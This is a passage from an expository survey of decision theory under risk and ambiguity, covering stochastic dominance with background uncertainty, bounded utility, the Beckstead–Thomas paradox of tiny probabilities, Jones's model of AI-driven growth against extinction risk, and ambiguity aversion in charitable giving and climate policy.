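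### One donor or all donors

Zhao also considers everyone's decisions together, rather than only those one person makes in a lifetime. Suppose the lobbying had a 1% chance of curing 200 people instead of 101. A donor who funded it ten times would still have a 90% chance of achieving nothing. But 10,000 independent gifts by many donors would cure 20,000 people on average, and the chance that they would cure fewer than the 10,000 guaranteed by surgery is below one in ten million. If we evaluate all donors' decisions together, they should fund the lobbying, and Mustafa, in Greaves and colleagues' example, need not split his $1,000 between two charities to reduce his own risk.

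A cautious donor might reply that she can't control what others give, and that she would like everyone else to take the risk while she pays for surgery. Zhao answers that she is then exempting herself from a rule she wants others to follow, although her position is no different from theirs. This answer relies on a claim about fairness that doesn't follow from decision theory.

Pooling helps less with extinction. Suppose donors are averse to risk in the difference they make, with R(x) = x². A donor whose gift has a one in a million chance of preventing extinction values it at a millionth of its expected value. If the whole community's gifts lower the risk by five percentage points, the community values them at a twentieth of their expected value. That is a huge improvement, but the value won't approach the full expected value, as it would for the lobbying, because a single event decides whether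 all the gifts made a difference. Donors who are averse to risk in the total value of the world don't have to choose between evaluating their own gifts and evaluating the community's, since the total already includes the effects of everyone's gifts.

### A sure 1 against an even chance of 2.2

Later gambles are only one source of uncertainty in a person's life. Most of the value in the world doesn't depend on anything she does, and she doesn't know how much of it there is. This background uncertainty can change her choices under REU. Sheila's list of 1,000 species didn't change hers because its length was certain.

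*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) shows that with enough background uncertainty, an option with a higher expected value can stochastically dominate a safer one. Almost no theory of risk allows choosing a dominated option, so even a risk-averse person would then have to take the gamble.

Suppose one option adds 1 unit of value for certain, and the other has a 50% chance of adding 2.2 units and otherwise adds nothing. Without considering anything else, neither option dominates the other. Now let the value of everything else follow a Laplace distribution with a scale of 8. Its density peaks at zero and falls exponentially on both sides, in proportion to e^(−|x|/8). About 95% of the probability lies within 24 units of zero.

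The choice between the gamble and the sure unit affects whether the total reaches a given level in only two cases. If the background is between 1 and 2.2 units short and the coin wins, only the gamble reaches the level. If the background is less than 1 unit short and the coin loses, only the sure unit does. Because the coin is fair, the gamble is more likely to reach the level if the background is more likely to fall in the first band, which is 1.2 units wide, than in the second, which is 1 unit wide.

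At high levels, the wider band clearly contains more probability, since it is also nearer the peak. At low levels it is further from the peak, where the probability is thinner, but with a scale of 8 the probability thins out so slowly that the wider band still contains 4.6% more, however low the level is. The gamble therefore has the better chance at every level and dominates, as it would at any scale above about 6. At a scale of 5, the narrower band contains more probability at low levels, so neither option dominates.

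Much smaller advantages can be decisive if the background is wider. In Tarsney's example, an option has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two lives. It beats doing nothing on average if the chance of saving two lives is above 25%. If the background follows a Laplace distribution and lies within 500 lives of its centre 95% of the time, the option dominates doing nothing once that chance is above about 25.226%.

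### Why one in a billion is different

Now replace the 50% chance of 2.2 units with a one in a billion chance of 10¹⁰. Its expected value is 10, far more than either of the other options. The table gives the chance that the total reaches various levels, with the same background as before:

| Level | Sure 1 | 50% chance of 2.2 | One in a billion chance of 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 96.38% | 96.39% | 95.90% |
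| 0 | 55.88% | 56.01% | 50.00% |
| 10 | 16.23% | 16.59% | 14.33% |
| 1,000 | almost none | almost none | one in a billion |

The long shot gives the best chance of reaching 1,000 but a worse chance than the sure unit of reaching any ordinary level. A larger prize wouldn't help, because the long shot can't raise the chance of reaching any level by more than one in a billion, while giving up the sure unit lowers the chance of reaching zero by almost six percentage points.

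Tarsney proves two general theorems that cover these cases, one of which gives a sufficient condition for dominance. The test is to take the difference between the two options' chances of reaching each payoff level, leaving out the background, and add up the advantages and disadvantages separately. For the 50% gamble, the advantages come to 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 and the disadvantages to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, a ratio of 1.2. The gamble dominates if this ratio is greater than the largest factor by which the background's density can change over the 2.2-unit range of possible payoffs. This condition guarantees dominance at scales above about 12, so it is stricter than necessary.

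The other theorem gives a necessary condition that the long shot fails. A gamble's greatest advantage at any level must exceed its greatest disadvantage after the background has blurred that disadvantage. The long shot's greatest advantage is one in a billion, while its greatest disadvantage after blurring is about 6%, the chance that the background falls within one particular unit near its peak.

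If the background follows a Laplace distribution, a chance p of any prize can dominate a sure benefit of c only if p is greater than about c divided by the distribution's scale. The long shot could dominate the sure unit only if the scale were about a billion instead of 8.

Tarsney proposes that people may rationally choose any option that no other option dominates. On this view, someone with a narrow background may accept or refuse the long shot, whatever its expected value. Someone who accepts REU or expected utility can use the theorems without accepting this view.

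### The shape of the tails

The results depend on how quickly extreme background values become unlikely. Tarsney requires the tails to be exponential or heavier, so that the density never falls by more than a fixed proportion per unit of value. The Laplace distribution only just meets this condition, and distributions with heavier tails meet it easily.

A normal distribution doesn't, because its density falls faster and faster with distance from the centre. If the background were normal with the same standard deviation as the Laplace distribution above, about 11.3 units, the gamble would be more likely than the sure unit to reach any given level above about −20, but less likely to reach any lower level. A wider normal distribution would move the crossing point further down but never remove it. A person who put enormous weight on the very worst cases could still refuse the gamble, even if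 those cases were almost impossible.

The argument rests on a judgment about extremely bad and extremely unlikely states of the world, where there is hardly any evidence. We rarely know that a normal distribution is right, and being unsure of its width makes the tails heavier.

### Small reductions in extinction risk

Consider again a project that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million, which saves 8,000 lives on average, counting only people now alive. The alternative saves 1,000 people for certain. By the rule above, the project dominates if the background has a Laplace distribution with a scale of more than about a billion lives. Anyone who cares about total value and has that much background uncertainty must then choose the project, unless their decision rule permits dominated choices.

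Evie's gift has only a one in 10²⁴ chance of saving humanity. For it to dominate 10 sure units of good, the background scale would have to be about 10²⁵ units, a million times the value of Pettigrew's long happy future. The argument therefore supports many projects with small chances of preventing extinction, but not every tiny chance of an enormous gain.

Background uncertainty could reverse Pettigrew's ranking of the three charities. The Happy Future Fund adds a hundred times as much probability to the long happy future as to the long miserable one. With a Laplace background, the fund dominates the status quo if the background's density changes by a factor of less than 100 over 10¹⁹ units, which requires a scale above about 2.2 × 10¹⁸. A donor with R(x) = x^1.5, who otherwise ranks the Quiet End Foundation first, would then have to prefer the Happy Future Fund.

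It is much less clear whether anyone has that much background uncertainty. Tarsney thinks that people who judge options partly by the total value in the world should be very unsure how much value it contains. But the background has to be independent of both the choice and its results, so uncertainty about humanity's long-term future can't count, because these donations are meant to affect that future. That leaves mainly uncertainty about the value of past lives and of any life elsewhere in the universe. The required scale may be realistic if other civilisations are common and their welfare matters as much as ours, but it probably isn't if Earth has the only conscious life.

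Tarsney defends the claim that happiness on a distant planet could determine whether to fund pandemic prevention on this one, while acknowledging that it looks implausible at first. The argument does not apply to donors who are averse to risk in the difference they make, because they subtract the background value before they apply their risk function.

### A future with no expected value

Heavy tails help Tarsney's argument, but very heavy ones can leave expected value undefined. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the expected value of the real future may be undefined in this way for anyone who adds up value impartially across time.

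In this model, life spreads to many places so far apart that no disaster can reach them all. Each settlement may die out or found new ones, and founding is at least as likely as dying out. The total value of the future, v, is roughly proportional to the combined lifespan of all the settlements, and is positive if life in them is good and negative if it is bad. For very large positive or negative values of v, the probability density falls in proportion to 1/|v|^1.5.

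The probability of more extreme futures falls too slowly for an average to exist. If we count only good futures with values up to some limit, each hundredfold increase in the limit makes their contribution to expected value ten times as large, and the contribution grows without bound. Bad futures behave the same way, so expected value becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined even if good futures are much more likely than bad ones.

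If the model has any probability above zero, the future as a whole has no expected value. We then can't use expected value theory to judge whether preventing extinction is better or worse than doing nothing, or even to conclude that two breakfast cereals with identical effects are equally good. Wilkinson answers the objection that growth cannot continue forever by saying that the model doesn't require infinite growth and that we don't know enough to rule it out completely. Assigning the model a probability of exactly zero avoids the problem, but that is a strong claim about physics.

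Risk-sensitive rules can restore the comparisons, but ordinary risk aversion is not enough. A concave utility function shrinks the contribution of extremely good futures but not of extremely bad ones, so expected utility is either still undefined or minus infinity for every option. REU with R(x) = x^1.5 or x² has the same problem. Utility has to flatten in both directions, which makes a person risk-averse about very good futures and risk-seeking about very bad ones. Wilkinson suggests a square root of the distance from zero, but even that flattens too slowly for this distribution. A cube root that keeps the sign of the value works. By that measure, preventing extinction is good if the future is more likely to be good than bad, and bad if the reverse is true.

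Stochastic dominance also ranks some options without an expected value. Saving a child today dominates doing nothing if it leaves the probabilities for the distant future unchanged. Reducing extinction risk does not dominate doing nothing, because survival makes both extremely good and extremely bad totals more likely.

Wilkinson argues that a stronger extension of expected value theory can compare these options while staying neutral about risk, and does not conclude that we need to be risk-sensitive. A limit on how good or bad the future could be would also solve the problem, because every option would then have a finite expected value.

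## A double-or-nothing bet on the Earth: concave and bounded value

A limit on how good an outcome can be would also settle whether to keep taking a bet that the economist Tyler Cowen put to Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in January 2022. FTX went bankrupt later that year. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Bankman-Fried agrees that he is a utilitarian and says he feels very strongly that utilitarians should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then asks whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing it, double or nothing.

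Bankman-Fried's two caveats are that the Earths must not interact, since people might otherwise have settled the second one anyway, and that in practice it would be hard to know the offer was real. He then agrees to treat the bet as a "pure hypothetical". When Cowen objects that repeated play will leave nothing, he answers that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence". This answer defends playing, though he never says outright that he would play.

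The arithmetic supports both of them:

| Rounds | Expected number of Earths | Chance that anything survives | Earths if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 |
| 100 | 7.24 | 6 in 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Each round raises the expected value by 2%, so an expected value maximiser never has a reason to stop. But someone who never stops is certain to lose everything in the end.

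### Refusing the bet

People with a concave utility function can refuse the bet and still maximise expected utility. Their function may be concave because they think a second Earth would add less value than the first, or because they are averse to risks to total value.

The square root is one suitable function. Another is v(N) = 1 − e^(−N/K), where N is the amount of good in the world and the constant K determines how quickly the curve flattens. This function is bounded, which means that it never exceeds a fixed limit, here 1. It reaches 63% of the limit when N equals K and 99% when N is about 4.6 times K. In the table, K is the value of one Earth:

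| Function | One Earth for certain | 51% chance of two | 51% chance of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (expected value) | 1 | 1.02 | 2.04 |
| Square root | 1 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| Bounded | 0.632 | 0.441 | 0.501 |

A slightly concave utility function is enough to refuse the original bet. Among power functions, any exponent below about 0.97 will do. But someone with square-root utility accepts if Cowen offers four Earths instead of two, and if he repeats the offer, she keeps accepting until almost nothing is likely to survive. If her utility function has no upper limit, some prize will be large enough to make her accept. REU has the same weakness if utility is linear. With R(x) = x^1.5, she refuses two Earths but accepts three.

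With the bounded function, however, no prize could persuade her to bet, because a 51% chance of any prize is worth at most 0.51, which is less than the 0.632 she already has. This result depends on K. If one Earth were worth only 1.5% of K, the curve would be almost straight over the first few doublings, and she would play twice before stopping, with a 26% chance of having anything left.

### A larger future or more lives now

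A bounded value function gives us more reason to protect a good future but less reason to make sacrifices for it. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of a long future with 10¹⁶ good lives, and K is 10¹² lives. The value of the long future is already so close to the limit that doubling the number of lives would add almost nothing. Someone with this function would refuse to double it even at a one in a trillion risk of extinction, while an expected value maximiser would accept any risk below 50%.

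Now suppose she can either save 1,000 people today or lower the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. By expected value, the reduction in risk is worth 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁶ = 10,000 lives, so it is the better choice. Under the bounded function it is worth only about 10 lives, so she saves the 1,000 people. (It would be worth only one life if the lives saved today always counted fully. But they count for almost nothing if the long future follows, so they have their full weight only in the 10% of cases where it doesn't.)

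Under the same curve, she therefore refuses both to accept a one in a trillion risk in exchange for doubling the future and to give up 1,000 lives to remove a risk of that size.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every way of avoiding reckless bets has a drawback. In their story, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers her a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then one for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, she has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and she dies that night.

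The general argument has four steps:

1. Start with any payoff that is certain.
2. Suppose that a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for a slight drop in its probability. Then some slightly less likely payoff is better than the certain one.
3. Repeat the trade. A finite number of slight drops can reduce the probability to any level above zero.
4. Suppose also that betterness is transitive: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The final long shot is then better than the original certainty.

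Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it accepts this conclusion for every certain payoff and every positive probability. They call a theory timid if it denies the second step, so that in some cases no finite increase in the payoff can make up for a slight drop in probability. The only other way to avoid the conclusion is to give up transitivity, which they mention but do not examine closely.

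Expected value, square-root utility and REU with unbounded utility are all reckless, while a bounded function is timid. If K is 1,000 years, the dying woman makes four trades, which give her a 99.6% chance of 10,000 years, and then refuses every larger prize that would require giving up another 0.1% of that chance.

Recklessness conflicts with some basic principles for comparing gambles. The St Petersburg gamble yields 2 units with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on, so its expected value is infinite. An expected value maximiser would give up any result of this gamble for another play, even though the second play is no better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble for every reckless theory, without assuming expected utility.

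Reckless theories also give great weight to tiny chances of infinite value. If a tiny chance of some huge finite payoff is better than a certain good, the same chance of an infinite payoff must be too. A civilisation that followed such a theory might spend nearly everything looking for infinite value instead of building a utopia, even if it was almost sure that infinite value was impossible. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that he found expected value hardest to apply to infinite values, but he did not think they could be ignored.

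Timidity can seem just as strange. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid theory holds that a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives would be no better. Now change the project so that it saves 10,000 lives when it works, but in 1% of the cases where it would have worked, it fails and saves 999. This looks like a clear improvement. After 1,000 such changes, each multiplying the main prize by ten and lowering the number saved in a failure by one, the project has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. The timid theory has to reject at least one of these changes, although the only downside of each is a 0.1% chance of saving one fewer life.

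Bounded functions can also make someone extremely cautious at ordinary odds. If 10¹⁰ years of happy life is close enough to the limit, the dying woman would prefer a coin flip between 10¹⁰ happy years and an hour of misery to one between 10⁸⁰ happy years and 3,601 seconds of misery, because the one extra second of misery matters more than all the extra happy years.

Bad worlds create another difficulty, because the same formula makes value fall faster and faster below zero. A world at −10K has a value of about −22,000. In Pettigrew's model of the three charities, with K at 10¹² units, the one in 10 million chance of a miserable future would outweigh everything else and make extinction preferable. If the function instead flattens equally in both directions, preventing extinction is the better option, because good futures are much more likely. But Beckstead and Thomas are sceptical of a lower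 limit, because further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they add up.

### Good lives in other galaxies

A bounded function also makes the value of an act depend on how much good exists elsewhere. If the rest of the world contains an amount B, an addition counts for e^(−B/K) of its full weight:

| Value of the rest of the world | Weight of an addition |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1K | 0.905 |
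| K | 0.368 |
| 10K | 0.00005 |

Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could be trivial just because wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago.

With this particular function, a known amount of value elsewhere reduces every addition by the same factor, so it doesn't change which of two charities is better or whether to take Cowen's bet. Value elsewhere does matter if we weigh the addition against something outside the function, such as a promise, or if we don't know how much value exists elsewhere.

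Suppose a distant galaxy is equally likely to be empty or to contain good lives worth 50K, and ignore everything else. Two projects are available, and neither affects the galaxy. The first has a one in two trillion chance of adding 50K, and can succeed only if the galaxy is empty. The second succeeds whenever the galaxy is full, which makes it a trillion times more likely to succeed, and it adds a trillion times as much. The bounded function still ranks the first project higher, with an expected gain of about 5 × 10⁻¹³ compared with less than 10⁻²² for the second, because the function is already very close to its upper bound when the galaxy is full.

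The same reasoning also favors other long shots. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, the people of a utopia have good evidence that their ancestors were also happy, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. A policy that would help a few people, and only if the conspiracy is real, can then rank above one that would help everyone if there is no conspiracy.

Other bounded functions give different results. Someone whose value function is v(N) = N/(N + K), with K equal to one Earth, refuses Cowen's bet if nothing exists besides the Earth, but accepts it if the rest of the universe is worth more than 48 Earths. In the second case, the curve is nearly straight over the small range that the bet affects.

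Defenders of a bounded function could apply it only to the difference a person makes, so that value in distant galaxies no longer affects the choice. Beckstead and Thomas reply that this invites the objections that Greaves and colleagues raise against difference-making, including that it can favor stochastically dominated options. Defenders could also give distant lives less weight, but Beckstead and Thomas think the best kinds of lives are just as valuable far away.

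### Average welfare in a large world

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, study theories on which the value of a world is not the sum of separate contributions from each life. Average utilitarianism, for example, ranks worlds by average welfare. For some of these theories, rejecting the sum makes less practical difference when the world is large.

They compare two ways of improving a world of 10 billion people with a welfare of 1. We can raise everyone to 2, or add new people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, average utilitarians will always raise the existing people to 2, however many new people we could add. Now suppose there are also 10 trillion people with a welfare of 1 whom neither choice affects, and that we could add 100 billion:

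| | Average if nobody else exists | Average with 10 trillion others |
|---|---|---|
| Raise 10 billion people from 1 to 2 | 2 | 1.0010 |
| Add 100 billion people at 1.5 | 1.45 | 1.0049 |

The ranking reverses because the average now has a very large denominator that neither option changes much. Tarsney and Thomas prove that as the unaffected population grows, average utilitarianism approaches a theory that adds up each person's welfare minus a critical level, which is the average welfare of the unaffected population. Each new person here adds about 0.5 to that sum, so the number of people matters again.

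This population includes past people and animals, and any life on other planets. Tarsney and Thomas argue that it is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population, and plausibly larger than all the populations our actions could ever affect. Average utilitarians may therefore have to accept that preventing extinction is extremely important because of the number of future lives at stake.

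But the same argument can also make the long future count as a loss. If the 10 trillion others had a welfare of 2, adding people at 1.5 would lower the average. A large world also doesn't make every bounded function behave like a sum. As the rest of the world grows, N/(N + K) becomes nearly linear for any fixed stakes, but 1 − e^(−N/K) keeps the same aversion to risk.

### A little confidence in an unlimited theory

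Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, supports the philosopher Bradley Monton's objection to limits on moral value. We can always imagine another orphan who could benefit from our choice, and her welfare matters as much as that of the orphans already counted. This is a strong objection to the claim that each additional life adds less value than the last. It has less force against someone who counts every orphan equally but is averse to risk in the total.

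People who believe value has a limit may not be sure of it. Beckstead and Thomas show that if we apply expected utility theory to uncertainty about morality, any confidence in an unbounded theory can make our choices reckless. Suppose someone is 99.9% confident in the bounded function and 0.1% confident in a simple sum, and the two theories agree about the value of the first few lives. Her combined function is 0.999 × (1 − e^(−N/K)) + 0.001 × N/K. She refuses Cowen's bet if the Earth is worth K, but accepts it if the Earth is worth more than about 24,500K.

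She can avoid this by following the theory she finds most likely. But then a theory she is 51% confident in determines every choice, however much is at stake according to the other. Baker concludes that the problem counts against maximising expected value across moral theories.

### Extinction risk in exchange for economic growth

The curve can apply to each person's standard of living instead of the total value of the world. Jones (2023) uses this approach in *The A.I. Dilemma* to ask how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster economic growth from artificial intelligence.

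The model gives death a utility of 0. It assumes that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times annual consumption per person. If we set today's consumption, c, at 1, three possible utility functions are:

| Curvature, γ | Utility of consumption c | Utility today | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 6 + log c | 6 | None |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 6 | 7 |
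| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6 | 6.5 |

With a curvature of 2, even infinite wealth would raise a person's utility only from 6 to 7.

In the simpler version of the model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. Society should use it until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, which is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is 33%. With a curvature of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, the ratio is five. A year of life is already worth more than five times annual consumption, so society should never start, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says that these risk figures are made up for illustration.

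The fuller version has a single risk of extinction when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Future utility loses 1% of its weight each year, before allowing for deaths. The table gives the highest acceptable risk:

| Curvature, γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
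|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

More curvature sharply lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth. It has much less effect if AI also extends life, because people who are already well off gain little from more consumption but a great deal from another year of life. Halving the death rate cuts the model's combined discount rate from 2% to 1.5%. This alone makes the future a third more valuable, enough to offset a 25% risk of extinction at any curvature.

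Caring more about the distant future strengthens both effects. With a curvature of 2 and infinite consumption, Jones lowers the discount rate from 1% to −0.45%. The acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, because society has more to lose. If the death rate halves, the lower discount rate instead raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

Jones's model leaves out spending on AI safety and the option of waiting until the technology is safer. It also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree.

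The high acceptable risks also depend on which quantity has a limit. Jones limits the value of a person's consumption in any year, but adds up years and people without limit. In a simple example with no discounting and a constant number of births, doubling life expectancy doubles total welfare, so Jones's planner would accept any risk of extinction up to 50%. With a curvature of 3, the planner in the fuller model would refuse to take a 3% risk of extinction for infinite wealth, but the planner in the simple example would accept Cowen's 49% risk for lives twice as long.

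## Preventing nuclear war at unknown odds: ambiguity aversion

Jones's planner has an exact figure for the risk of extinction, but nobody has one for the risk of nuclear war, because there has never been a full-scale nuclear war from which to estimate the odds.

Buchak's *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023), the published version of the 2019 lecture that Pettigrew mentions, considers a donor who faces this problem. She can give to a health programme with well-known results, such as bednet distribution, or to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which might slightly lower the probability of nuclear annihilation. Ambiguity aversion, the preference for options with known probabilities, seems to favour the health programme, but that depends on exactly what the donor doesn't know.

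### Ellsberg's urn

The standard example comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

Most people would rather bet on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies that black is more likely than red, since yellow wins either way. REU can't fit both choices either, because it also starts from one probability for each event.

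The usual explanation is that people prefer the bets with known chances, which are one in three for red and two in three for "black or yellow". Ellsberg says people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates, without expecting the worst.

Maxmin expected utility turns this into a rule. The chooser has a set C of admissible probability distributions, and

value of an option = the minimum, over all P in C, of its expected utility under P

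Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, derived the rule from axioms about preferences. The main axiom, uncertainty aversion, is roughly that hedging between two equally good options never makes things worse. In the urn example, a bet on black could have no chance of winning, and so could a bet on yellow. But choosing between the two colours by a fair coin flip gives a one-in-three chance of winning, whatever the mix of black and yellow.

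Maxmin considers only the most pessimistic distribution. Alpha-maxmin also considers the most optimistic one:

value = α × (maximum expected utility) + (1 − α) × (minimum expected utility)

If α is 0, this is maxmin, and any α below one half is ambiguity-averse.

The smooth model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji uses every admissible distribution. The chooser assigns each distribution P a weight M(P), works out its expected utility, and applies a function φ before averaging:

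value = the sum, over all P, of M(P) × φ(expected utility under P)

If φ is a straight line, only the average probability matters. If φ is concave, bad distributions count for more, just as bad outcomes do under a concave utility function. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, illustrate the model with φ as the square root and equal weights on two possible urns, one with 60 black balls and one with 60 yellow.

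With the utility of $100 set at 1, all three rules produce the choices that Ellsberg described:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Maxmin | Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.25 | Smooth, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

### An unknown risk or an unknown remedy

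Suppose the risk of nuclear annihilation is somewhere between 1% and 10%, and a programme is sure to cut it by a tenth. Suppose also that a safe future is worth 1 and annihilation 0. Maxmin judges each option by the highest risk it might carry, which is 10% without the programme and 9% with it. The world is therefore worth 0.90 without the programme and 0.91 with it, a gain of 1% of the future's value. At the midpoint of the range, a risk of 5.5%, the gain is only 0.55%.

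Now suppose the risk is known to be 5.5%, but the programme might remove anywhere from none to a fifth of it. The gain at the midpoint is again 0.55%, but in the worst case the programme does nothing, so its value under maxmin is zero.

| What is unknown | Gain at the midpoint | Maxmin | Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.25 | Smooth, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The size of the risk | 0.55% | 1% | 0.78% | 0.56% |
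| The programme's effect | 0.55% | 0 | 0.28% | 0.55% |
| Both | 0.55% | 0 | 0.05% | 0.56% |

(The smooth column puts equal weight on the ends of each range and converts the result back into the original units.)

If a health programme offered a sure benefit of 0.7%, an expected value maximiser would choose it in every case. A maxmin donor would choose to prevent nuclear war if the risk were the only unknown, but would choose the health programme if she doubted that the prevention programme worked. So ambiguity aversion, like risk aversion, can favour either option. These figures all assume aversion to ambiguity about the world. A donor who instead applied maxmin to the difference she makes would value prevention at only 0.1% even in the first row, which is the gain if the risk is 1%.

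The square root hardly changes anything because the value of the world stays between 0.90 and 0.99, where the curve is nearly straight. A mild dislike of unknown odds, like the one that explains Ellsberg's choices, may therefore have little effect on a donor's choice when the risk of catastrophe is fairly small. A large effect requires a much more concave φ or one of the rules that depend only on extremes.

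### Health, nuclear war and a colony on Mars

Buchak compares three programmes in a toy model where a terrible event has a utility of −100, a wonderful one 100, and anything else 0. The health programme adds just over 1 unit if neither event happens. "Existential insurance", such as the campaign against nuclear weapons, lowers the chance of the terrible event by one percentage point. An "existential lottery ticket", such as a programme to colonise Mars, raises the chance of the wonderful event by one percentage point. All three add exactly 1 unit of expected utility.

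To model ambiguity, Buchak replaces the one-point change with a range centred on one point. The table uses the widest range, from zero to two points, and assumes that each extreme event starts with a probability of 5%:

| Gain from each programme | Expected utility | REU, R(x) = x² | Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.25 | Both attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Preventing nuclear war | 1 | 1.91 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
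| Colonising Mars | 1 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

A risk-averse donor ranks prevention first, health second and Mars last, as in Buchak's lecture, while an ambiguity-averse donor ranks health first and prevention and Mars equal. A donor with both attitudes ranks Mars last, and the order of prevention and health depends on which attitude is stronger, though in this example the two almost cancel out.

Buchak concludes from this that, if the programmes are equally good on average, risk aversion alone never makes health the best of the three. People who prefer health because they "don't like to gamble" may instead be averse to ambiguity, or to risk in the difference they themselves make.

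But the model assumes that the risk of nuclear war is known and only the programme's effect is unknown. If instead the risk is between zero and 10% and the programme is sure to remove a fifth of it, the average gain is still 1 unit, but with α at 0.25 prevention is now worth 1.5 units and health about 1. The donor's dislike of ambiguity then favours prevention. For a disarmament campaign, both the risk and the effect are unknown, and it is hard to say which the donor knows less about.

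Buchak also asks whether a donor with $200 should split it between two charities. Suppose every $100 adds 2 units of good if the charity's method works and 1 if it doesn't, and nothing else in the world is uncertain. If the charities are equally promising, a risk-averse donor has the same reason to split the money as Mustafa had, unless the two methods are bound to succeed or fail together.

For ambiguity-averse donors, splitting helps only if the unknown probabilities limit each other. For example, two Alzheimer's research programmes might rely on rival theories, one with a 25% chance of working and the other with a 75% chance, but the donor has no idea which is which. Giving $200 to either programme has an expected benefit of 2.5 or 3.5 units, while splitting the money has an expected benefit of 3 in both cases, so a maxmin donor splits it. If both chances could be 25% at once, the expected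 benefit of splitting could also be as low as 2.5, and she would gain nothing from it.

These results change when the rest of the world is uncertain too. If most other donors already support one theory, a cautious donor should give all her money to the other, as a hedge on everyone's behalf. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that when other people's welfare is at stake, we should reject this sort of caution altogether and maximise their expected welfare.

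### When climate experts disagree

The size of these effects in a real policy problem depends on how much experts disagree and about what. In *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks Under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni (2017) study the possible collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat towards the North Atlantic. They use interviews that Zickfeld and colleagues conducted with 12 climate scientists, 11 of whom estimated the chance of a collapse at different levels of warming. Their estimates for 6°C of warming ranged from zero to 90%.

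Berger and colleagues give the experts equal weight and add their estimates to DICE, a standard model that balances the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. In the model, a collapse permanently destroys 20% of GDP from 2100. The planner follows a version of the smooth model with separate parameters for aversion to risk and aversion to disagreement among the experts, and she is ambiguity-averse if the second is larger.

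| Risk aversion | Aversion to disagreement | Extra cut in emissions, 2010–2100 | Carbon price in 2015, per ton | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collapse possible | – | 0 | $17.70 | 3.1°C |
| 0 | 0 | 13.4% | $20.40 | 2.91°C |
| 1 | 1 | 15.3% | $20.80 | 2.89°C |
| 1 | 10 | 18.8% | $21.50 | 2.84°C |
| 10 | 10 | 42.4% | $27.00 | 2.50°C |

Most of the extra cut in the fourth row comes from including the possible collapse. Ambiguity aversion adds 3.5 percentage points, the difference between the third and fourth rows. Raising risk aversion as well has a much larger effect.

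Ambiguity aversion favours cutting emissions here because the experts disagree much more about a hot world than about a cool one. Berger and colleagues prove a more general result for an ambiguity-averse planner whose absolute aversion to ambiguity doesn't change with her expected utility. She cuts emissions more than an ambiguity-neutral planner would if doing so reduces the variance of the experts' probabilities, and less if it increases the variance.

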